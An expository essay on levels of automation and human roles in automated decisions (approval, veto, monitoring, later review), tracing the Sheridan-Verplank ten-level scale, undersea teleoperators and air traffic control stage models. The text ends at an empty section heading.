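# Levels of automation and what it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

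## Human roles in an automated decision: approval, veto, monitoring and later review

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, defines automation as any device or system that does, wholly or partly, something a human operator used to do. What counts as automation therefore changes over time. An electric starter motor counted when drivers still cranked engines by hand but no longer does, while cruise control still counts. The definition includes partial automation, and many automated decisions leave some of the work to a person. Engineers rank these arrangements by level of automation, meaning how much of a function the machine performs and how much authority it has. The best-known ranking has ten steps. Policy makers mostly speak of humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Both sets of terms describe what a given person can do about a given decision,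 and until when.

### One benefit claim, four arrangements

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job applies for housing benefit. A computer program compares her application with tax records, mistakes a one-off severance payment for monthly income, and produces an incorrect refusal at 9 a.m. on Monday. The agency could give a human any of four roles in this decision, and the program would make the same mistake in each.

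Suppose an official must approve the result before any letter goes out. The refusal sits in a queue with the evidence attached, and the official may or may not spot the severance payment. If the official is off sick for a week, the claimant has to wait until the official returns.

If the official has a veto instead, the refusal letter goes out unless they object within 24 hours. The screen looks nearly the same, except that it now has a clock on it. If the official is off sick that day, the applicant is refused, whereas under an approval rule the decision would only have been delayed.

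With monitoring, the program issues each decision immediately, without asking an official first. The official watches running totals on a dashboard and can halt the program. If the program refuses a woman's claim at nine on Monday, the refusal takes effect then. By eleven, the official might notice that refusals are at three times the usual rate and halt the program. That protects people whose claims are still waiting, but it doesn't undo the decision on the woman's claim, which somebody would have to reverse.

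In a retrospective review at the end of the month, an auditor draws 100 of the month's 4,000 decisions at random and checks them by hand. The chance that any particular claim is among them is 1 in 40. If the program made the same mistake in 50 claims, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 70%. The audit is therefore a reasonable way to find a fault in the program, though it would probably miss an error in a single claim. Once the fault is found, the agency can repair it and reopen the other affected claims.

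### What happens if the human does nothing?

The four roles can be distinguished by what happens if the human does nothing. Under approval, the decision does not take effect. Under a veto, it takes effect when the window closes, and under monitoring it takes effect at once. Under retrospective review, it has already taken effect by the time the review happens. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of loose talk about humans in loops, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest that designers ask a similar question, namely whether the machine goes ahead unless somebody halts it or waits for a positive instruction.

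In aviation, automation under "management-by-consent" cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, while under "management-by-exception" it can start actions by itself. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the pilots' most common reason was control. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, when workload was high, or when the task was not critical. Pilots have the least attention to spare for catching a bad action when time is short or workload is high, so their preference for exception in those conditions is understandable but not obviously safe.

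The difference between approval and veto is easy to overlook because both have one person consider one case. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five levels of control over an attack and puts "must approve" directly next to "restricted time to veto". The ten-step ranking also puts approval next to veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two differ in kind, not degree, because an approval requirement blocks a decision until someone acts, while a veto window lets it go ahead unless someone acts. The example of the sick official supports their argument, since the official's absence blocks the refusal if approval is required but lets it through if there is only a veto.

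Requiring approval is not always the cautious choice. If the program had correctly found the woman eligible, waiting for the absent official's approval would have delayed her rent money by a week.

Whether a person can still prevent a decision's effect depends on whether they review it before it takes effect, not on how much time has passed. If an agency held back every decision until an auditor had finished, the auditor could prevent harm even when reviewing the decisions a month later (Baum and Laux make this point about batch review). The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the period before an output takes effect as the stage at which oversight can matter most.

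Whether the effect can be undone depends on the decision and hardly at all on the human's role. Back payment can make good a month of missing benefit, but it cannot give the woman her flat back if the landlord has evicted her in the meantime. An agency that relies on retrospective review in effect assumes that it can repair its mistakes. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance for companies from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), names reversibility among the factors to weigh in deciding how much human involvement a decision needs.

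These questions do not establish whether the person's involvement does any good. An official who must clear 300 refusals by five o'clock may approve them all without checking them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and repeatedly ask for permission. According to the EDPS, a process amounts to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Similarly, under EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), routinely applying automatic results without influencing them does not count as human intervention. An official who approves everything this way still has the approval role, because no letter goes out without their click,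 but provides no safeguard.

A person who monitors automated decisions and never steps in can still contribute something. Baum and Laux observe that watchful inaction makes no causal difference to the decision that goes through, but that the watcher would have stopped the decision if it had been defective. From outside, a month without interventions looks the same whether the official was vigilant or inattentive.

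### Supervisory control

In control engineering, a loop is a path that returns to where it started. For example, a thermostat reads a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then reads the resulting temperature. Supervisory control means directing such a loop without taking part in its moment-to-moment operation. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of an expert workshop, compares it to managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

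Under their strict definition, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as motors and valves). Their broader definition does not require a closed loop. The computer only has to condense complicated data for the person or expand the person's commands into detailed actions, even without immediate feedback.

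A supervisor works through a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. A benefits manager completes the cycle by setting the eligibility rules, configuring the program, watching the dashboard, halting a bad run, and reading the auditor's findings. Supervisory control is therefore broader than any of the four roles and can include both monitoring and later review.

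The benefit office may not contain a loop at all. Wilson and colleagues consider the loop a poor metaphor for decision systems because information reaches these systems from many places and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them. Their objection applies here, since the woman's refusal goes out by post and the program receives no information about what happens to her afterwards. At best, the office fits the broader definition.

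### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

Phrases such as "in the loop" are widely used. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, reports that almost all practitioners agree that a human in the loop is the current default, and that they widely expect humans to move "on" to the loop as confidence grows. But formal British and American military doctrine does not use the expression "in the loop", according to *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a guide to military AI ethics from Principles into Practice.

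Under the Singapore framework, a human is in the loop when no decision goes ahead without a person's affirmative act, as when a doctor consults an AI system about possible diagnoses and then makes the diagnosis. A human is on the loop when they supervise the system and can take control if something unexpected happens. Humans are out of the loop when the system has full control and nobody can override it, as with an online shop's product recommendations. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) makes much the same distinctions and adds that human approval suits separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while leaving humans out may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

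On these definitions approval is "in" and monitoring is "on". The other two roles cause trouble.

| Role | If the person does nothing | Can the person still prevent the effect? | Loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing takes effect | Yes | In |
| Veto | The decision takes effect when the window closes | Yes, until then | On (Baum and Laux) or in (Crootof and colleagues) |
| Monitoring | The decision takes effect at once | Only by stepping in beforehand | Usually on |
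| Retrospective review | The decision has already taken effect | No, only the effects of later decisions | Out, for the individual decision; some writers say "on" or "over" |

Baum and Laux place a human with a veto "on the loop", because the process yields a decision without that person. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), places the same human "in the loop". It counts anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, whether to change it, approve it or put it into effect, including people who merely rubber-stamp, and it notes that others would call some of these people "on" the loop. The three use this broad definition because they study how law treats the individual attached to a particular decision, and lawmakers tend to insert such individuals without checking that they can do the job. The definition suits that purpose, but it gives the same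 label to an official who must approve a decision and one who has 24 hours to veto it. The strict sense, in which "in the loop" means that the process cannot produce a decision without the person, is more useful for understanding what happens by default.

Retrospective review is even harder to classify. Nobody could have changed the refusal of the woman's claim before it took effect, so humans were out of the loop for that decision. Baum and Laux nevertheless class periodic review as a delayed form of "on the loop", because it corrects the process that will make later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results "over the loop", and warns that this person sees individual harm late. In the Singapore framework, "over the loop" is another name for "on the loop". A contract that promised a human "over the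 loop" could therefore mean someone who can intervene while the system runs or someone who only reads quarterly figures.

Some of the confusion comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three separate fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses are used for further training. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) uses the phrase for an operator who handles supervision and exceptions, which stricter definitions would call "on" the loop. Labels can also overstate how much control the person has. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counts a weapon with a human on the loop as effectively out-of-the-loop if the supervision is too limited. A more useful record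 would follow *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) and state whether the person only reviews, can intervene, or has final authority.

### One system, several loops

Even with an agreed definition, whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is being considered. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with an elevator. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Sheridan and Hennessy had earlier used an elevator to illustrate the simplest form of supervisory control. Their operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing, and is therefore on the loop for the doors.

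In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The driver holds all these positions on a single journey, so whether a human is in the loop depends on which of the car's functions is meant.

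A benefits office can also use different levels of human control for different steps. An official might approve every refusal while payments go out automatically, and an earlier program might sort claims by fraud risk, which determines the ones the official sees first. The agency could then truthfully say that a human approves all refusals, without mentioning that nobody reviews the sorting. Mixing levels like this can be deliberate and sensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the level of human control to the stakes, with individual approval above a certain value or for vulnerable people. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the idea to loops of design, deployment, operation and governance, which is broad enough that practically every system has a human in the loop.

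### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

So far, "out of the loop" has described a design in which no person can affect the individual decision before it takes effect. Research on operators uses the same phrase for a state of mind, in which the operator has lost track of what the automation is doing. The resulting slowness or inability to take over is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Wilson and colleagues explain the double meaning by distinguishing a control loop, which carries instructions, from an information loop, which is what a colleague means when asking to be "kept in the loop", normally without expecting to act on the information.

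A person can have information about an automated decision without having control over it. The National Research Council describes automation whose operations the human can follow but cannot change or override. That operator does not have the monitoring role as defined here, which requires the power to step in. An official who has clicked yes on refusals for a year without opening a file has control but lacks information. No refusal letter can go out without the official's approval, but the official could not explain why the program refused any of the cases.

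## Undersea robots and the ten-level scale of 1978

The ten-level scale of automation comes from a study of underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory reviewed what engineers knew about teleoperators, vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. The 188-page report covers undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms and the performance of human operators. Its abstract mentions the "degree of automation" but no scale of levels. PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia run by a society of petroleum engineers, credits Sheridan and Verplank with one of the first published statements that automation is not all or nothing. Partial automation was a practical matter undersea because neither a human nor a computer could do the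 work well alone.

### Why the operator needed a computer on the vehicle

In 1966 searchers found a lost hydrogen bomb on the seabed off Palomares, Spain. It lay on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible *Alvin* got snagged while attaching a marker and had to work loose. After that *Alvin* kept its distance, and CURV, an uncrewed vehicle, attached the lines and raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan (1979) use the episode in *Superman* to introduce remote vehicles, more than 50 of which were operating within ten years.

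Safety was part of the case for these vehicles. Below about 100 metres, divers and submersible crews needed elaborate equipment to stay alive. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and one survey described 39 emergencies involving 22 submersibles. The cost advantage was less clear. For a welding job deeper than about 40 metres, an unmanned vehicle cost less per hour on the bottom than any alternative. But divers worked about four times as fast as teleoperators on average, so using the vehicle did not necessarily make the whole job cheaper.

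Communication was also a problem. A long cable is heavy and drags in the water, and the main alternative is to send signals as sound. Brooks and Sheridan put the speed of sound in water at about 1,600 metres per second, so a signal from a vehicle at that depth takes one second to reach the surface. A sound link also carried only about a hundredth as much data as an optical fibre, and a coarse television picture of 128 by 128 points took another two seconds to transmit. An operator who moved the arm would therefore wait about four seconds to see the result, one for the command to go down and three for the picture to come back. In earlier experiments on remote arms for use in space, delays made tasks take at least four times as long.

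A fully autonomous robot would have avoided the wait, but in the late 1970s nobody knew how to build one for jobs that differed every time. Computers could manage only short, well-defined parts of a job. Supervisory control suits these conditions because the operator sends only a brief coded instruction, and the vehicle sends back only the information the operator needs. The operator still has to wait for signals to travel, but no longer after every small movement.

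### SUPERMAN and the nut

Thurston Brooks, a master's student under Sheridan, built a system called SUPERMAN to try this out with a mechanical arm in an MIT laboratory. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe how the human handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer handled the well-defined ones. The operator could drive the arm with switches, a joystick or a "master" arm whose movements the working arm copied. The operator could also teach the computer a routine by moving the arm to each position in turn and pressing a button to record it.

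One such routine took a nut off a bolt:

1. Move the hand to the nut.
2. Grip the nut with a set force.
3. Turn the hand by 180 degrees.
4. Pull outward, away from the bolt.
5. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the bolt. Move back, let go and start again from step 1.
6. If the pull meets less resistance, the nut is free and the routine ends.

The force test in step 5 let the arm make as many turns as the nut required without human input. The routine also worked on nuts in different places and at different angles. The operator brought the hand to the nut, and the computer recalculated every later position relative to that starting point by multiplying matrices that describe the arm's six joints. Another routine dropped the nut into a box in a fixed place. The operator could chain the two routines and run both with one button.

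While a routine was running, the operator could take immediate manual control by pulling on the master arm, or by using the switches if the arm was in that mode. Pressing STOP instead froze all movement until the operator either let the routine continue or returned the system to standby. The working arm moved under computer control while the master arm stayed where it was, so their positions no longer matched when the operator took over with the master arm. The operator had to get past this mismatch before choosing whether to resume the routine.

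The operator's role here is closest to monitoring, one of the four roles in the benefits example. The operator ordered the routine but did not approve each turn of the nut. The operator could stop the arm, but this only helped if they noticed that something was wrong. If a damaged nut turned without moving along the bolt, the force test would give the same result every time, and the arm would keep turning the nut until somebody intervened.

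Brooks and Sheridan tested the system on six tasks: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, taking samples, operating a valve and digging. Even with no delay and good visibility, computer control could improve on every form of manual control except the master arm with force feedback, which let the operator feel what the working arm was touching. Whether the automation helped depended on how good the manual controls were. Delay and murky water would presumably have strengthened the case for the computer, since the operator at the master arm also depends on fast feedback.

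### The ten levels

SUPERMAN is one way to divide work between a human and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale lists ten such ways in order. Most people cite a shortened version, usually from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The short wording is older than that paper. Prinzel's *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003) takes almost the same list from a 1987 work by Sheridan. The table shows the short version beside a paraphrase of the 1978 levels from Designing Buildings' *Automation*, an article in a construction-industry encyclopaedia.

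| Level | Shortened version | 1978 levels, as Designing Buildings paraphrases them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The human does the task and hands it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The computer helps to work out the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The computer also makes suggestions, which the human need not follow |
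| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The computer selects an action and the human decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The same |
| 6 | The human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | The computer informs the human, who may cancel the action |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human | The same |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked | The same |
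| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to | The same |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | The computer decides whether to act and whether to inform the human |

The two versions differ most at the ends. At level 1 of the older list, the human does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the bottom of the 1978 scale in the same way. This suits an undersea arm because the operator is on a ship and a machine has to turn the nut, even if the human makes every decision. The shortened version leaves out this machine, which makes the scale easier to apply to office work or medicine. Some summaries mix the two versions. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, attribute to the 1978 report a level 1 with no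 automation, but their next three levels follow the older wording.

At level 10, the computer chooses whether to inform the human in the older list, but ignores the human entirely in the shortened version. Level 6 changed from a right to cancel to a "restricted time to veto", which makes the deadline part of the definition. For an official with 300 refusals to check, the length of that window could matter more than the right itself, but neither version sets a minimum.

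### Authority and information on one scale

Different levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern who generates the options. The computer may list them all, narrow them down or name a single one, but nothing happens until the human chooses. Levels 5 and 6 concern who must act for the choice to take effect. From level 7 upward, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mostly in what the human finds out afterwards.

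In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski noted a similar break. They were NASA engineers working out how much autonomy to design into a new crewed spacecraft. They read levels 2 to 4 as about who makes the decision and levels 5 to 9 as about how to execute it, with levels 1 and 10 as the limits of both.

So the scale mixes authority with information, and its evenly numbered steps represent unequal changes. At level 8 the computer reports on request, instead of automatically as at level 7. Going from level 5 to level 6 replaces approval with a veto, so when the official is off sick, the computer's decision goes ahead instead of waiting. A benefits agency could truthfully describe this second change as moving up one level out of ten.

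The scale has no separate levels for monitoring and retrospective review. Both would fall between levels 7 and 9, but these levels do not specify whether the human can halt the program, reverse the decision or only read about it. Proud and colleagues addressed this in their own scale for carrying out actions. At two of its levels, the computer acts automatically but the human can override it afterwards. The top level is the only one at which the human cannot interact with the computer at all.

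Even the order of levels 8 and 9 is debatable. At level 8, the operator can find out anything by asking, but learns nothing without asking. At level 9, the computer chooses what to report, and a good program might report every serious fault without prompting. Which level leaves the operator better placed to step in depends on the operator's habits and the program's quality, which the scale doesn't measure.

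### Objections to a single scale

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the board's reasons at length. The board called attempts to turn the levels into a roadmap for developing new systems "unproductive". It thought that people often misread Sheridan's scale as implying that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that each level is a harder engineering target than the last. A real mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each may divide the work between human and computer differently.

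In the nut routine, for example, the operator decides to remove the nut and orders the computer to do it, which is level 1 in the older wording. The computer then decides after every turn whether the nut is free and acts on the answer without asking, which is level 7 or above. Because no single level describes the arm, there is good reason not to assign levels to whole machines, but it may still be possible to assign one to each decision.

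Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that "autonomy" covers two different properties: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than they were allowed to, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the reverse, giving a machine more freedom than it is competent to use, over-trust. The ten levels can describe how much freedom a machine has but not how competent it is, so they cannot distinguish these two errors. For example, a benefits program that refuses claims without human approval is at level 7 or above whether it is wrong in one case in a thousand or one in three.

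The same article lists seven objections to levels in particular. The authors think that levels:

- treat different kinds of work as if they were equivalent;
- do not always have a consistent order;
- ignore the context in which the machine operates;
- encourage people to see simultaneous activities as sequential;
- neglect teamwork;
- are not centred on human needs;
- give designers too little guidance about what to build.

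Several of these objections would apply to almost any one-line description of a complicated system, and a short scale can be useful without telling a designer how to write the software. The objection about order is more damaging because Sheridan and Verplank offered an ordered scale, and the problem with levels 8 and 9 supports that objection. The sequence from human approval to human veto to the computer acting first is sounder, since the human loses some power to prevent the effect at each step.

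Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the article, also works on interdependence, meaning the ways in which people and machines rely on each other during a shared task. On this view, automating part of a job moves that part to a machine but also creates new things that the person and the machine need from each other. An operator who no longer turns the nut by hand can't feel the thread jam, and needs some other sign that the arm is stuck. The arm needs someone to place its hand on the right nut. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that people working with a machine should be able to observe, understand and predict its state and actions, and that it should respond to direction when something goes wrong. Two arms at the same level on the 1978 scale could differ greatly in these respects.

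### High automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also dislikes the single scale, but he rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which he attributes to Johnson. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) complains that designers learned from the ten levels to expect less human control whenever they added automation. He admits that he repeated this idea in a textbook of his own. His alternative has one axis for automation and another for human control, so a design can be high on both.

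This gives four regions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | His usual goal for complex, poorly understood tasks |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

His examples of automation that gives people finer control include surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in places that are difficult to reach. He does not want every device in the top right. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and a pianist may not want help. He also marks out dangerous extremes. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated system that relied on a single sensor for the wing's angle to the airflow. The manual did not describe the system, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Too much human control can also be dangerous, so aircraft have interlocks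 that keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

SUPERMAN is a reasonable example of both qualities at once. The operator could press one button to run the whole job and tug the master arm to take back control. The ten levels obscure this possibility because they rank systems largely by what the human gives up, so a higher level means less human control almost by definition. Shneiderman uses "automation" to mean how much the machine does, which is separate from how much control the human has.

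His diagram is less helpful for comparing particular arrangements because it has no rule for deciding how high a system belongs on the control axis. A designer could count both a program that needs approval and one that allows a 24-hour veto as "high human control" and place them at the same point. The old scale is more precise for that comparison, even though it makes the difference look small.

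### Replies and repairs

Sheridan seems never to have intended people to rely so heavily on the levels. In a 2000 remark that Shneiderman quotes, he called it surprising that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". This is a fair answer to the complaint about roadmaps, and the Defense Science Board itself accepted that the levels had served as a tool for describing what was happening inside a system. But his remark does not address the mixture of authority and information in the levels, which is a problem even for someone who only wants to describe a system.

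The argument resumed in 2018 in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises. The issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the assumptions behind such frameworks. Kaber's doubts concern evidence more than wording. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied to the article, Kaber suggests that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so their predictions fail to match real-life observations. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree, and want researchers to spend less time on constrained artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. They also welcome Kaber's proposal to broaden the models beyond information processing.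 On this account, whether levels predict performance is a question for experiment.

Proud and colleagues had already made a more modest change for their spacecraft. They kept levels but used a separate eight-level scale for each of four kinds of function: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They warn that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting. Separate scales meet the board's objection to giving a whole vehicle one number, and they remove generating options from the scale that covers approval. On the acting scale, however, approval and veto are still adjacent, at levels 3 and 4.

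## Air traffic control and the four-stage model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work a machine can take over into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each type can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine a high level of one with a low level of another. In 2003, Proud and colleagues gave each kind of function its own scale. Many later writers call the four types "stages".

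The model grew out of a 1990s study of air traffic control by a US National Research Council panel, which Wickens chaired and which included Parasuraman and Sheridan. Airlines were pressing for more flights through the same airspace, and the panel examined how far computers should take over from controllers. Its report *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) contains an early version of the model with three scales, for information, decisions and actions. The panel had used the ten-level scale in *Flight to the Future*, but came to think that the scale describes only the choice of an action. A computer that chooses which aircraft to display influences the controller before it offers any options, and none of the ten levels covers this.

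### One predicted conflict, stage by stage

Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross. One is 80 nautical miles west of the crossing point, flying east, and the other is 84 miles south of it, flying north. Both are flying at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. At this height controllers generally have to keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

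**Information acquisition.** With little automation, the controller sees every aircraft in the sector and has to pick out the two that matter. A more automated display highlights this pair and greys out the rest. A still more automated display hides the aircraft that the software classes as irrelevant.

The difference between highlighting and filtering matters most when the software is wrong. Suppose a third aircraft is flying level at 34,000 feet near the crossing point, and the software misjudges it as irrelevant. If the controller separates the first two by sending the northbound one down 1,000 feet, this creates a new conflict. The controller cannot see the conflict on a filtered screen because the third aircraft is hidden, but could still notice it on a highlighted screen, although the aircraft is grey and easy to miss.

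Highlighting has its own risks. Under the human factors design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers should cue the most important information when it must be updated quickly, but the standard warns that wrong cues can be harmful. It also calls for automated and non-automated cues to be equally prominent, so that users can look for evidence that the computer is wrong before acting. These two rules are hard to satisfy together because a highlight works by being more prominent than everything else. A reasonable compromise might be to highlight the pair of aircraft but show their actual tracks and speeds as clearly as the alert.

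**Information analysis.** Somebody then has to work out whether the two aircraft will get too close. A controller without help watches two moving symbols and projects them forward mentally. The National Research Council panel lists this among the things controllers do badly. A computer needs only the positions, headings and speeds. After $t$ minutes the eastbound aircraft is $80 - 8t$ miles short of the crossing point and the northbound one is $84 - 8t$ miles short, so the distance between them is

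$$d(t) = \sqrt{(80-8t)^2 + (84-8t)^2}$$

The aircraft are closest at $t = 10.25$, when they are about 2.8 miles apart. They would break the 5-mile limit just before the ten-minute mark.

More automation at this stage could turn the time remaining into a priority score, so that the controller deals with the most urgent pair first. It could also attach an estimate of confidence to the prediction. This is important here because if a headwind slowed the northbound aircraft by 19 knots, the closest distance would grow to about 5.2 miles and there would be no conflict. A controller who sees only a red alert can't tell that the prediction depends on the wind.

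**Decision selection.** The controller could turn one of the aircraft, slow it down or change its altitude. The ten levels apply at this stage. At level 2 the computer lists every manoeuvre that would work, and at level 4 it suggests one, say a descent to 34,000 feet for the northbound aircraft. At level 7 it chooses the descent, acts on it and tells the controller afterwards.

**Action implementation.** The controller can speak the instruction over the radio, or press one key to send the computer's wording by data link, a text channel between ground and cockpit. The pilot can then enter the new altitude by hand, or the message can load automatically into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft. If both steps were automatic, computers on the ground would be steering aircraft with little human involvement. No planner intended this in 1998, but the National Research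 Council panel thought designers could gradually come close to it, and that pilots would probably lose track of what the messages contained. The panel recommended that messages affecting control of the aircraft never load without an active choice by the pilot.

### Two systems for avoiding the ground

Parasuraman and colleagues place two real systems on the decision scale. A ground proximity warning system detects that an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain and tells the pilot to pull up. It is at level 4, because it recommends a single manoeuvre and the pilot can ignore it. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, designed for combat aircraft, is at level 7, because it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot doesn't respond.

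The warning system and the automatic one both have to sense the aircraft's position and predict a collision, so their information stages look similar. They differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing. A pilot who passes out in a tight turn will hit the ground if the aircraft has only the warning system, but will probably survive if it has the automatic one.

The automatic system takes over only when recovery is almost impossible, so a pilot who pulls up in time keeps control throughout. The level 7 rating doesn't reflect this timing. It would equally describe a computer that took over at the first sign of decreasing ground clearance, which pilots would presumably hate.

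### How far to automate each stage

For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend different limits on automation for different stages. These limits closely follow those of the 1998 panel, which gives much of the reasoning for them.

| Stage | Highest recommended level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High, if the system is reliable | Controllers are poor at spotting rare events and tend to see what they expect |
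| Information analysis | High, if the system is reliable | Controllers are poor at projecting flight paths and holding details in memory |
| Decision selection | High for low-risk tasks, but level 4 for risky and uncertain ones | Consequences are hard to predict, and controllers may lose awareness and skill |
| Action implementation | High for routine actions, but partly manual if the computer has selected a risky one | Carrying out the action encourages the controller to review it |

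The pattern comes partly from a judgement about what people are good at. Controllers solve problems well when they have accurate information that stays on the screen, and the National Research Council panel thought they could clearly outdo computers on problems that called for creativity or knowledge from a distant field. The panel was judging the software of 1998, so this part of the argument is the most likely to be out of date.

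The argument from risk rests on how uncertain an action's consequences are, so it holds even if computers are good at choosing. The panel contrasts handing an aircraft over to the next controller with giving an aircraft an instruction. A handover has predictable consequences, so a computer can do it. An instruction is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. In the example, the northbound pilot might be avoiding a storm just below, and even a better algorithm could not take that into account unless somebody gave it the information.

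The panel would consider going above the level 4 limit if the design prevented controllers from losing vigilance, awareness, skills and teamwork, and if they could still recover when the automation failed. The FAA included the limit in its 2003 standard as something designers "should" observe, but used the stronger "shall" to forbid automation that removes the user from command.

The automatic ground collision system seems to break the panel's rule because the rule treats risk and uncertainty together. Few decisions are riskier than one made seconds before impact, but this one involves little uncertainty, since pulling up is almost always right. There is also no time to ask the pilot. The FAA's standard makes a similar allowance for time. It lets automation block a user's action with no means of override only if the user has too little time to decide.

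### Error trapping

Suppose the computer suggests the descent to 34,000 feet and the controller accepts it. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that when a machine selects a risky action, a person should still do part of the work of carrying it out, because this helps catch errors, a benefit they call "error trapping". They cite evidence from data entry, where people who typed in an instruction by hand caught more errors than people who pressed a single "accept" button. The National Research Council panel had also advised that controllers should enter or speak an instruction themselves when the computer narrows the options to a few, and especially when it suggests only one.

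Requiring the controller to say "descend to 34,000 feet" makes level 4 different from level 5 in practice. The 1998 model allows a controller at level 4 to send the suggested instruction by pressing one key, which is hard to tell apart from approval at level 5. In both cases the controller reads a suggestion and presses a key, and the computer sends the message. If a key press were enough, a designer could comply with the limit at level 4 by labelling the button "send" instead of "approve".

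Manual execution takes time, and people make typing errors. It may also divide work that people do better in one piece. Under another rule in the FAA's standard, based on a 1996 study, designers should either automate a "behavioural module" completely or leave it completely manual. A behavioural module is a set of actions that someone has performed together so often that it takes very little effort. Automating only part of one brings no advantage and may make performance worse. If choosing an instruction and speaking it form such a module for an experienced controller, then the computer should not choose the instruction while the controller speaks it. The two recommendations could both be right, since a controller who is slower and less fluent may also be paying more attention. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the computer is wrong.

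Error trapping also catches only errors that are visible in the instruction. A controller who says the new altitude aloud may notice that it is below the minimum for the area, but saying it aloud won't reveal the third aircraft that the software removed from the screen.

### Newer air traffic systems

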